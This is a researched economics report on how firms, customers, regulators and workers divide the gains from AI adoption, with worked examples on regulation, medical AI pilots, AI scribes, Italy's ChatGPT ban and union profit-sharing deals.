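| Stage | Net margin, outside technology | Net margin, technology | Revenue per employee, outside technology | Revenue per employee, technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
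| Exploring | −1.7 points | +2.8 points | −4% | −7% |
| Pilot | −2.7 points | +2.7 points | −4% | −9% |
| In production | +2.4 points | +4.3 points | −1% | −8% |
| Deep integration | +12.6 points | +5.0 points | 0% | −8% |

Outside technology, margins fall at the pilot stage and rise at deep integration, a pattern Yu and colleagues call a J-curve. Both changes are statistically significant, but they stress that all these results are correlations. They suggest that companies outside technology may have more routine work left to automate, or that those expecting to benefit most adopt AI most aggressively.

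The 12.6-point margin gain is too large to be a plausible effect of AI. The law firm in the earlier example, an unusually favourable case, would add only 4.4 points to its margin. If AI had saved enough labour to add 12.6 points, revenue per employee should also have risen, and it did not. Headcount was about 20% higher at these companies after they reached deep integration. Since revenue per employee was unchanged, their revenue must also have grown by about 20%. A growing company can spread its rent and head-office costs over more sales, which raises its margin with or without AI.

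Only 19 companies outside technology ever reached the top score, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 points. When Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same broad sector and year, the gain is 15.0 points outside technology and 2.6 within it, and the early fall in margins is no longer distinguishable from zero.

A few extreme values may account for part of that early fall. In the raw data for all sectors, the average margin is 10% at the pilot stage and 12% at companies with no AI use. One company lost more than eight times its revenue in a pilot year, which alone lowers the pilot average by almost a percentage point. The median margin is 12% at the pilot stage and 11% without AI, so a typical company running an AI pilot may have had no dip.

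#### What Tobin's q adds

Technology companies that are only exploring AI have a Tobin's q (market value relative to assets) about 13% higher than when they did not use it. For those with deep integration, the premium is about 15%. Because the two premiums are so close, investors are probably not pricing what each company has achieved with AI.

The premium mostly disappears when Yu and colleagues compare technology companies with one another in the same year. Technology shares rose as a group while more of these companies adopted AI, so the premium reflects the sector's boom more than any company's own use of AI.

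Outside technology, deep AI integration is associated with a q about 23% lower. Two companies account for much of this difference: Align Technology, which makes dental aligners, and Paycom, which makes payroll software. Their share prices fell after 2022 because of weak demand and slower growth, just as they were adopting more AI. Without them, the difference shrinks to 13% and is only borderline significant. Because the result depends so heavily on two companies, it is weak evidence of how investors value AI outside technology.

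### Do firms within a sector differ more?

Knowing that an S&P 500 company is a retailer or an insurer is a poor guide to how far it has gone with AI. The scores for 2025 imply that about a third of the variation in AI adoption lies between industry groups and two-thirds between companies in the same group. Without the three technology groups, the share between groups drops to about a fifth. The calculation infers the number of companies in each group from the published percentages.

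Smaller firms also vary widely in their use of AI. Even in the information sector, more than six in ten US businesses were not using it in late 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that sectors where more firms used AI before generative AI also tended to have more firms using it in 2025–26, with a correlation of 0.89. Among industries within the same sector, a different measure of early AI use has a correlation of only 0.21 with later adoption, though usable data for that measure are missing for most industries.

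Some of the variation is between departments within a firm. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* surveyed 60 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. More than 80% of firms in each of finance, health care and media had deployed new AI tools broadly in data and technology work, but only about three in ten financial firms had done so in sales and growth. The percentages are rough because each sector had only about 20 companies, but they differ much more between departments than between sectors.

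All of this concerns adoption. No study has yet divided the *gain* from AI into a part due to the sector and a part due to the firm, but the saving formula suggests that the split could differ from the one for adoption. Suppose a badly run law firm puts only 20% of its freed time to use and a well-run one 90%. The first saves 2.1% of its costs and the second 9.5%, and the difference is due entirely to management. A grocery chain as well run as the better law firm saves 0.49%, less than a quarter of what the badly run law firm saves.

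## How regulation changes what firms gain and keep

A firm can use AI well and still keep little of the saving because of the rules in its sector. It may have to go on paying a person for work that AI could do. A regulator may set its prices, or an insurer may pay only for certain kinds of work. But regulation can also raise a firm's return by keeping competitors out.

### Rules that require a human

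In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not seen a doctor. Patients upload photos of their face, and the system chooses from a fixed set of topical treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to issue prescriptions. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can adjust a rule for one product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of checks on Nolla. The costs in the table are illustrative and assume that a doctor costs $150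 an hour, takes two minutes to check a prescription and checks a 10% sample in the last stage.

| Stage | What the doctor does | Cost of checking, per prescription |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it goes out | $5.00 |
| About 500 more | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | $5.00 |
| After that | Reviews a sample each week | $0.50 |

In the first stage, the doctor's check uses up a patient's entire first monthly fee. The second stage makes the service faster, but it saves no labour if doctors still check every prescription. They save labour only by checking a sample instead. Even then, some labour costs remain because, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla keeps clinicians available around the clock and refers patients who don't improve to them.

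An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers repeat prescriptions at $4 each. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and that reviewers then sample about 10%. On the same assumptions, checking first costs $5 a renewal, which is more than the fee and adds up to $1,250 per class. After that, it averages 50 cents a renewal. This is worthwhile for a common drug, but a class with only 100 renewals a year would need two and a half years to get through the first stage, longer than the pilot lasts.

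The firm also takes on a legal risk when it saves part of the wage. Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic doctor will remain the named prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and that Doctronic has accepted liability for any problems on behalf of itself and its doctors.

A compulsory check adds to a firm's costs only if the firm would not have done it anyway, and a careful firm might do much of the checking without being required to. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the renewal pilot because, it said, every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. That danger is real, although doctors also have an interest in keeping this work. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. At that rate, a doctor would have chosen differently for up to 20 of the 500 patients in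 the second stage, although doctors also disagree with one another.

Nolla's permission also ends in October 2027. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. If the system counts as a medical device under federal law, it may also need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company has less reason to invest heavily in a service it may have to withdraw after a year.

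### Approval costs, licences and competitors

Rules that make it expensive to enter a market can protect the firms already in it. The two-firm market described earlier had a price of 100 minus total output and a unit cost of 40. Suppose any number of firms can now enter it, but each must spend 150 a year on regulatory approval. AI then cuts the unit cost by 6 and, for simplicity, is assumed to be free.

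| | Before AI | With AI, anyone can pay for approval | With AI, only three licences exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Price | 55 | 47.2 | 50.5 |
| Profit per firm, after approval | 75 | 24 | 122 |

Before AI, a fourth firm would have earned 144, too little to pay for approval. With AI it earns 174, so it enters, and the three older firms are left with a third of their former profit. An approval cost therefore protects them only while a new firm would earn too little to cover it, whereas a fixed number of licences protects them however large the saving from AI is. Profit falls unusually steeply here because the market is small and a whole firm enters at once.

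The BCG consultants regard banks as an oligopoly protected by regulation, but licensing requirements don't stop existing banks from undercutting each other. Rules on AI itself may matter more for which banks gain. In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance that banks should have their models, including those they buy, checked by people who did not build them. If such a check costs $500,000 and a lending model saves $5 per application, a bank with a million applications gains $4.5 million, while one with 20,000 loses $400,000, so only the larger bank has a reason to use the model.

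#### AI medical devices

Medical devices offer a chance to see whether approval protects profits. Shermatov and colleagues used the FDA's list of 1,247 AI devices as of December 2025 and linked it to patents, scientific papers and company accounts. They concentrated on radiology, heart disease and neurology, which account for over 90% of the devices, and worked in three stages:

1. They predicted how many outside partners a firm had per AI research paper, using its number of AI papers and its distance from the nearest centre of AI research.
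2. They used those partnerships and the firm's AI patents to predict whether it would bring an AI device to market, and how many.
3. They related the predicted devices to value added per employee and to profit margin.

One more outside partner raised the probability of introducing an AI device by 4.7 percentage points at firms with up to 500 employees and by 2.8 points at larger ones. Shermatov and colleagues estimated the stages in sequence and then jointly. The table shows the approximate effect of each additional device. A 2% rise in the margin, for example, takes it from 10% to 10.2% of revenue.

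| Effect of one more AI device | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per employee, stages in turn | +3% | +4% | +5% |
| Value added per employee, stages together | +11% | no clear effect | +17% |
| Profit margin, stages in turn | no clear effect | +1% (borderline) | +2% |
| Profit margin, stages together | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The estimated productivity gain is probably too high. Another version of the estimate is based only on whether a firm introduced a device. In that version, moving from no chance of introducing one to certainty would more than double value added per employee at small firms and multiply it by five in the full sample. Effects this large are hard to believe. A firm with many AI papers and patents probably has better scientists and more valuable products whether or not it introduces an AI device. Shermatov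 and colleagues could not compare firms with their own past because many appear only once in the data. The full sample also fails a statistical test of the instruments, though the small and large firms pass it separately.

Margins do not rise as clearly as they should if approval kept competitors away, and the approval route may explain why. About 94% of the AI devices went through a procedure in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the first company to get a new kind of AI device approved can make approval easier for the next. Start-ups were also more likely than other firms to introduce AI devices in most versions of the analysis, so the cost of approval did not keep all newcomers out.

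But the sample includes only companies that have had at least one device cleared. It excludes those that gave up because of the cost, so the data could greatly understate the protection that approval gives. Costs may also be higher in Europe, where the AI Act of 2024 adds transparency and risk management requirements for high-risk AI to the existing rules on medical devices.

### Savings that last until the next price review

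Electricity and water companies often have no direct competitors, so a regulator limits what they can charge. Suppose a regulator resets a utility's allowed revenue every three years to match its costs, including a fair return for its owners. An AI system would save the utility $3 million a year for ten years, and the owners would have to pay a one-time setup cost of $5 million. The table ignores interest.

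| When the saving begins | Owners keep until the review | Owners' result after the $5 million | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a review | $9 million | +$4 million | $21 million |
| One year later | $6 million | +$1 million | $24 million |
| Two years later | $3 million | −$2 million | $27 million |

The project is worth $25 million whenever it starts. But a utility that is ready two years after a review would lose money by starting then, and would do better to wait a year. Waiting would reduce customers' gain from $27 million to $21 million and delay their lower bills by three years. If the regulator let the utility recover the $5 million cost from customers, the utility would gain whenever it started, and customers would still gain at least $16 million.

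For a saving that lasts indefinitely, the owners' share is

share kept = 1 − 1 / (1 + r)^T,

where r is the interest rate and T the number of years until the review. At 5% interest, owners keep about 14% with three years to go, 22% with five and 32% with eight. Longer intervals give utilities more reason to invest in AI, but customers wait longer for lower bills.

A regulator can reduce this trade-off by basing each company's revenue on the average cost of similar companies. If a utility is one of ten such companies and saves $3 million, it lowers its own allowance by only $300,000. It keeps the rest until the others make similar savings, much as it would in a competitive market.

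Some savings can reduce a utility's profit even before the review. Many regulators let utilities earn a return on the value of their equipment. Suppose AI helps a utility make better use of its existing power lines, so it no longer needs a new $100 million line. If the allowed return is 9% and the utility can raise money at 7%, it gives up $2 million a year by not building the line.

Price reviews also hide gains when researchers measure them by revenue per employee. Once the regulator cuts the allowed revenue, that figure falls back even though the staff supply as much electricity as before, as in Case B in the first section. Almost half of the utilities in the S&P 500 showed no sign of using AI in 2025. Price regulation may be one reason, but utilities also have relatively little office work, and a mistake can cause a blackout.

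### Who gains when AI writes the doctor's notes

In health care, how an insurer pays can matter more than how well the AI works. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A doctor with 1,000 patients who each visit three times a year would earn $300,000 whether the insurer paid $100 per visit or $300 per patient per year. An AI scribe costs $3,000 a year.

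| What the doctor does with the scribe | Result if paid per visit | Result if paid per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the same patients 3% more often | +$6,000 | −$3,000 |
| Takes on 3% more patients | +$6,000 | +$6,000 |
| Writes fuller notes, which support 3% higher charges per visit | +$6,000 | −$3,000 |
| Goes home earlier | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |

A practice paid per visit earns more from extra visits and fuller notes, whether or not patients become healthier. A useful innovation can also reduce its revenue. If AI helps the doctor settle a question by message, the practice loses $100 unless someone else takes the appointment, while a practice paid per patient loses nothing.

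Fixed payments still leave an incentive to document more, because insurers often pay more for sicker patients. Digital Health Insights reports that AI scribes also raise the scores that measure how ill a doctor's patients are. If higher scores raised the fixed payment by 3%, the $3,000 loss in the third row would become a $6,000 gain.

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1,565 doctors in one health system between January 2023 and April 2025, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. According to their university, UCSF, adopters billed 5.8% more than non-adopters, measured in the units used to set fees in Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the difference is worth $3,044 a year per doctor.

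Visits rose by only 2.8%, so billing per visit must have risen by about 3%, accounting for roughly half of the extra revenue. The researchers could not tell whether the doctors provided more care or only recorded it more fully, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*. Insurers did not reject more claims. Fuller notes might correct years of undercharging, and one family doctor wrote on LinkedIn that doctors had always done the work the notes now record. If the notes are not correcting undercharging, much of the gain is a transfer from insurers, and eventually from the people who pay premiums and taxes.

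Whether the scribe pays for itself depends on its price. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* gives a price range of $99 to more than $600 per doctor per month. The $3,044 a year comes to $254 a month, which falls within that range. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports a larger study, which compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who did not and found $167 a month in extra revenue from additional visits. Only 32% of users turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits, so heavier use might bring in more. For now, a hospital that buys one of the expensive products to gain extra visits is likely to lose money.

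This may be why suppliers now emphasise billing. *Policy brief*, an article on what it calls the coding arms race, quotes Ambience Healthcare's claim that its AI scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity, a rival, gives away a basic scribe, so other suppliers need something else to sell. Some clinicians also associate scribes with billing. Those quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said that AI did not help them see more patients, and many valued it for meeting payers' requirements.

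Insurers have begun to use AI to review and reduce these charges. If they succeed, doctors and insurers will both be paying for AI tools whose effects on charges largely offset each other. A hospital that drops its AI scribe could still be worse off than one that keeps it, because insurers would keep reviewing its claims.

### What Italy's ChatGPT ban reveals

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority unexpectedly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The service returned four weeks later. Because the authority did not act for economic reasons, researchers could use the ban as a natural experiment to estimate what access to AI is worth.

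Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, paired 228 listed Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. They counted firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI. During the ban, exposed firms in Italy did about 4 percentage points worse on the stock market than other Italian firms, while exposed firms elsewhere in Europe did 4.7 points better than other firms there. They estimate the damage as the difference, almost 9 points. Two other ways of measuring exposure gave similar results.

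A month without ChatGPT cannot explain a 9% fall in exposed firms' share prices. A firm valued at 20 times its annual profit earns about 0.4% of its value in a month, so even a firm that earned nothing during the ban should have lost less than half a percent. Investors must have feared a much longer ban, or something else moved the shares. If investors saw a 25% chance of losing ChatGPT permanently, a 9% fall would imply that access was worth 36% of an exposed firm's value, which is far too much for a chatbot released only four months earlier.

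The shares also did not recover in the two months after the ban ended. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained worried about European regulation, but firms in France or Spain faced much the same privacy law. The estimates also give more weight to large companies, so events at a few of them could have strongly affected the results. The study is better evidence that investors considered AI restrictions harmful to exposed firms than of how much access was worth.

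*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Experienced programmers in Italy did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their overall output did not change. Less experienced programmers there produced more and better code without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity.

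This is the opposite of the result for customer support, where beginners gained most from AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky think that beginners lost time on wrong answers they could not recognise. That explanation was plausible in 2023 but applies much less to current models, which make far fewer mistakes of this kind. The ban was also easy to get around, and GitHub Copilot remained available throughout.

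Financial analysts provide a cleaner comparison, because those in Italy and those abroad often follow the same company. Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely than analysts abroad to issue a forecast for the same firm. In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they used software that detects AI-written text to check that Italian analysts had used AI less. The result shows that a rule on AI reduced how much professionals produced, though the forecasts they did issue were not necessarily less useful.

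### Does regulation lower returns or protect them?

A rule that slows the use of AI can also raise profits. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm's profit fell from 400 to 364 once both had bought the AI tool. Banning the tool would return each firm's profit to 400, but customers would lose the 168 they gained from it. A firm's profit is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good for anyone else.

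The effect of regulation on a firm's returns depends largely on whether its rivals must follow the same rules. A firm loses when a rule binds it but not its rivals, and exposed Italian companies seem to have lost ground to foreign competitors in this way. If a rule binds every firm, they may all avoid a costly race, though small and young firms can still suffer more than others. During the Italian ban, the shares of smaller firms did about 7 points worse than those of larger ones, relative to matched European firms, and younger firms trailed older ones by a similar amount. The Italian market as a whole barely moved. Bertomeu and colleagues take this as a sign that the ban shielded established companies from challengers, although listed companies are rarely small challengers.

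There is more direct evidence that rules slow the use of AI or keep its labour cost in place than that they protect profits. In Utah, the terms of the pilots clearly show the cost of a doctor's check. In theory, rules can protect profits where the number of licences is fixed, but the medical device data show no reliable rise in margins. For most firms that use AI, rules on its use probably lower the return, at least until regulators have enough experience to relax them.

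Utah's approach has both effects to some degree. A waiver for one product lets its owner save on labour while the ordinary licence rule still applies to everyone else, so the first company to get one also gets a head start. The state has already authorised a second company, August AI, to renew routine prescriptions. If more follow, the $4 fee should fall towards the cost of computing and the remaining checks, and patients will receive most of the saving. If the state grants only a few waivers, the companies that hold them could keep that saving instead.

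## How labour relations divide the gains

A firm's staff can also claim part of what AI saves. In Case C of the first section they get all of it, but this is rare. Their share depends mostly on how much losing them would cost the firm, and on whether they bargain before or after the firm has paid for the AI.

### Rent sharing and hold-up

Economists use the word rent for profit beyond what owners need to keep their money in a business. Under rent sharing, workers with bargaining power get part of this profit as higher pay. They can do so without a union, because a firm that has become more profitable loses more when an experienced employee leaves and will therefore pay more to keep that person.

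Patents offer a good way to measure how firms share gains with workers, because the patent office's decision can change a firm's profits suddenly. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compared US firms whose applications were initially allowed with firms whose applications were initially rejected. When the patent was valuable, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar available for pay and profit. Workers who had been at the firm since the year of the application got about twice that share, while starting pay for new hires did not change.

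The same bargaining power can also prevent investment. Paul Grout analysed this problem, known as hold-up, in a 1984 article on investment without binding contracts. Suppose an AI project costs 10 and yields 14. Once the firm has spent the 10, it can't get the money back, and the workers can demand half of the full 14. The firm would then lose 3, so it doesn't invest if it expects this demand. If both sides agree beforehand to split the net gain of 4, the firm earns 2 and goes ahead.

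The problem is smaller when the firm can still cancel part of the cost:

firm's result = (1 − s) × (R − A) − S,

where s is the workers' share, R the yield, A the cost the firm can still avoid when it bargains, and S the cost it has already sunk.

| | Bargaining after all 10 is spent | Agreement beforehand | Bargaining when 8 of the 10 is a subscription the firm can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to divide | 14 | 4 | 6 |
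| Workers receive | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Firm's result | −3 | +2 | +1 |

Rented AI is therefore less exposed to hold-up than a system the firm builds itself. But the firm cannot recover the staff time it spends redesigning work, which is often the larger cost. Hold-up should therefore deter firms from ambitious reorganisations more than from buying chatbots.

The example also assumes that the two sides bargain only once. If they bargain every year and workers take 7 this year, the firm may not propose a project next year, which gives workers a reason to ask for less. AI can also weaken workers' bargaining position if it makes them easier to replace.

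### What workers received in exposed US industries

Makridis and Johnston summarise a working paper on the division of these gains in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school. They use administrative data covering over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. An industry can be more exposed to generative AI in one state than in another because its mix of occupations differs. In their example, oil companies in Texas employ a different mix of programmers and bid writers from those in Oklahoma.

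By 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure had raised output by about 10%, employment by 3.9% and the total wage bill by 4.8%. The table applies these results to an industry with output of 100 and wages of 60, the wage share that Makridis and Johnston assume.

| | Before | With higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Wages | 60 | 62.9 |
| Remainder | 40 | 47.1 |
| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 57.2% |
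| Output per worker | – | +5.9% |
| Pay per worker | – | +0.9% |

Makridis and Johnston conclude that workers capture about 29 cents of every dollar of AI-driven output growth, because wages rise by 2.9 out of the extra 10 in output. They also state that labour's share of output falls by five percentage points, but on their figures the fall is about three.

They describe the other 71 cents as profit, but they infer this rather than measure it, and that money also has to cover equipment and software. The calculation also leaves out customers. Because the comparison is within an industry, it doesn't capture a price cut by the whole industry.

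Most of the 29 cents is pay for additional workers, so it can't be compared directly with the almost identical result for patents. On a comparable basis, raises accounted for only about 9 cents of each extra dollar of output per worker, so by this measure AI involved much less rent sharing than patents did.

A more basic doubt is whether AI caused the growth. An output gain of 10% is far larger than anything executives have reported, and the effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston point to earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot and to a 139% jump in venture capital for AI start-ups that year. But few firms were using such tools in 2021, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs that people could do from home during the pandemic. If remote work helped these industries grow, the 29 cents partly reflects how firms and workers divided the gains from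 remote work.

Employment rose by about 4% where AI needed a person to work with it, and wages rose too. Employment did not clearly change where AI could work alone, and total wages fell slightly. The employment gains were concentrated in states where people changed jobs often before AI arrived. States with low turnover had no employment gains and smaller wage gains.

Collective bargaining covers only about 12% of US workers, so most of the others can put pressure on an employer mainly by leaving. Makridis and Johnston therefore want governments to remove obstacles to changing jobs, such as unnecessary licensing rules. Low-turnover states may also differ in other ways, such as how fast their economies were growing.

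### Profit-linked bonuses at Korean chipmakers

Unions at South Korea's two large memory-chip makers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, have negotiated an explicit share of profits. These companies sell the chips that AI runs on, so their windfall comes from scarce hardware and is weak evidence of the return to firms that use AI. But their agreements show how a profit-sharing rule works when the sums are very large.

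In September 2025, SK hynix agreed to pay 10% of its operating profit as bonuses for ten years and removed the cap on individual payments, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Labor and Management Reach Tentative Agreement on 6% Wage Increase* (2025). The company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for 2026. Nam (2026) calculates in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* that this would create a bonus pool of 25 trillion won, or roughly 700 million won (about $500,000) for each of some 35,000 employees.

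This rule should discourage investment much less than the hold-up example suggests. A company deducts the cost of its equipment when it calculates operating profit, so the staff take a share of something close to the net gain. On the project that costs 10 and yields 14, they would receive 0.4 and the firm would keep 3.6. The rule still deters some investment, because operating profit does not deduct the return that owners require. If owners want 10% a year, a new factory has to earn 11.1% before the staff take their share.

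Management asked to change the ten-year promise after one year. It proposed paying 60% of the bonus in company shares instead of cash, and production workers rejected the plan by 25 votes. They accepted an even split between cash and shares in September 2026, with 57% in favour. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*, reports that the scheme is to run until 2034 and that the company may defer up to 3% of wages in a loss-making year. SK hynix will also make up the difference if the shares have lost value by the first day staff can sell them, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것"*. Employees therefore share fully in the gains of good years while carrying little of the risk.

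In the hold-up theory, workers reopen the bargain after the firm has invested. In this case the employer reopened it, and some employees set up a new union in protest. An agreement made before the investment solves the hold-up problem only if each side believes the other will keep it.

Samsung's workers obtained similar terms in May 2026 after threatening an 18-day strike. *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (Jin and Kim, 2026) reports that Samsung will pay 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit as bonuses in shares. It will pay them only if its annual operating profit exceeds 200 trillion won through 2028 and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. Samsung's share price rose 6% on the day workers approved the deal. Investors may have preferred an expensive agreement to a strike, although enthusiasm for AI was also lifting other chip shares.

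The cost appeared in the accounts almost at once. Lee (2026), in *Samsung Electronics' Q2 profit tops Nvidia's record on AI chip boom*, reports that Samsung's operating profit for the first two quarters of 2026 was about 147 trillion won after it set aside nearly 20 trillion for bonuses. 홍, 이 and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q 성과급 충당금 빼면 영업익 '106조'…글로벌 빅테크 1위 '대기록'*, put the provision at about 17 trillion. On these figures, the bonuses reduced operating profit by 10 to 12%.

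Dividing the bonus pool among the staff also caused trouble. Samsung will spread 40% of it across the chip division and allocate the rest by each unit's performance (Jie, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special bonus in spring 2027*). A memory worker with a salary of just over 80 million won might receive 750 million won, while colleagues who make other kinds of chips would get about 240 million. One of those colleagues told Jin and Kim that it was ironic to be "depressed despite receiving more money".

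Those estimates come from 박 (2026), in *[사이드B] 삼성 반도체 성과급, 이제 '주총' 관문 통과해야*, who also reports that since March 2026 Korean companies have needed their shareholders' approval to pay staff in the company's own shares. Samsung's shareholders will vote in March 2027. SK hynix has promised cash if its shareholders refuse, but Samsung has announced no alternative.

Some shareholders have sued the head of SK hynix, arguing that the company needs shareholder approval for any bonus tied to operating profit. *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz* (Nam, 2026) reports that the industry minister also opposes such bonuses, arguing that investors bear the risk but had no part in the negotiations. A large union federation replies that negotiating how to share the gains from work is one of a union's most basic tasks.

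Employees of ordinary AI users could gain much less this way. In Case A of the first section, AI adds $1.5 million to the firm's profit. A 10% share would be $150,000, or about $395 for each of the 380 remaining employees.

### Limits on automation in US ports

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts bargained over the technology as well as pay. After a three-day strike in 2024, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, won a contract that runs until September 2030. It raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years, according to Fortune (2025).

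The previous contract prohibited fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only with worker protections (S&P Global, 2023). The settlement published by USMX, the employers' alliance, keeps the older terms except where it changes them. The new contract also bars AI from clerical work and requires at least one union worker for each of certain types of crane, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. An employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day.

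Ports can still introduce semi-automated cranes, but they have to add one job for each, including cranes already in place. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* notes that this still takes less labour than working without the technology. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes to its existing 116. If each added job is full-time at $63 an hour, the 152 cranes would add about $19 million a year in wages. The port must expect the cranes to be worth that, either because each replaces more than one worker or because they move more containers.

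A staffing rule can eliminate the owners' return on some projects, whereas a 10% profit share leaves them most of the gain from every worthwhile project. Under the port contract, owners gain nothing from automating clerical work, however good the software becomes, but they still keep whatever faster cranes earn beyond the cost of the required staff. Employers can reopen all these terms in 2030, so some of the saving is delayed rather than lost. The software will probably be better and cheaper by then, so the delay costs them less than it appears to.

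### Writers, actors and digital replicas

Hollywood's writers and actors won contract clauses on AI in 2023 after strikes of 148 and 118 days. Under the writers' contract, studios could not require writers to use AI and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers. Studios also could not use such material to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Without that last protection, a studio could have generated a rough script and paid a writer the lower rate for a rewrite.

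Actors won the right to consent to digital replicas of themselves. A studio that made a replica with an actor's participation and used it in the same film generally had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. Suppose a replica replaces ten days of an actor's work at $2,000 a day, and each day of filming costs the studio another $50,000 in crew and equipment. The studio still owes the actor $20,000 but could save up to $500,000 on crew and equipment. A clause like this protects the worker's income while preserving the studio's main reason to use the technology.

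Neither contract gave writers or actors a percentage of the savings from AI. The strikes were expensive for both sides, but AI was only one of the issues, so the lost production doesn't measure what the AI clauses cost.

### German works councils

In Germany, employees at a workplace can elect a works council, which has a legal right to be informed and consulted and can veto some decisions. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This includes many AI tools, because they record what each user does. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, works councils that have to assess an AI system have been entitled to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

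A company doesn't always need the works council's consent. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without it, because the company could not see what they did there. But a firm that avoids negotiations this way can't connect the tool to its own records, and the larger gains often come from doing so.

Works councils are not allowed to strike, and they generally may not negotiate pay that unions and employers' associations settle. They can delay an AI project but have little power to demand a share of its profits, so hold-up is less likely. They can still ask for retraining, a promise of no redundancies or other concessions in return for their agreement.

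For the firm in the first section, which saves $1.5 million a year after paying for its AI, a six-month delay would cost $750,000. The expert's fee would be small by comparison. If the tool stays useful for five years, consultation would have to raise the yearly saving by about 11% to make up for the delay. It could do so by helping the firm put 67% of the freed time to use instead of 60%, because employees know which parts of their work AI could take over and can easily withhold that knowledge if they fear for their jobs.

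### Do strong labour institutions lower the return?

Studies of earlier investment give conflicting answers. Barry Hirsch's 2004 review of research on US unions found that unionised companies tended to earn lower profits and invest less, as the hold-up theory predicts. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examined a 1994 German reform that ended the requirement for newly founded stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. Firms founded just before the reform, which kept worker representatives, paid no higher wages than those founded just after it and, if anything, invested more.

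The two results are compatible. US unions usually bargain over pay with a single employer, so they can take a share of the returns on an investment after that employer has made it. Worker representatives with a minority of seats on a German board can't do this, but they learn about the company's plans early and can pass on workers' objections. Both results concern ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

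Adoption rates also give some reason to doubt that strong labour institutions keep firms from using AI. Collective agreements cover roughly 82% of Danish workers, and according to Eurostat, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, the highest rate in the European Union. However, Denmark also has unusually good digital services and makes it fairly easy to dismiss staff, either of which could explain its lead. Adoption rates also don't show whether firms earned a return on their AI investment.

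The best direct support for consultation comes from a 2022 OECD survey of workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reported that employees whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effect on their performance and working conditions. But employers that consult their staff are probably better managed in other ways, and the survey recorded opinions, not output or profit. Consultation might also be more necessary now, since employees in the four-country survey expected AI to add jobs while their executives expected it to remove them.

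European firms that use AI pay higher wages. They may be sharing profits, hiring more skilled people or rewarding staff for making the technology work. Only profit sharing clearly comes at the owners' expense, so the higher wages are not evidence of lower returns.

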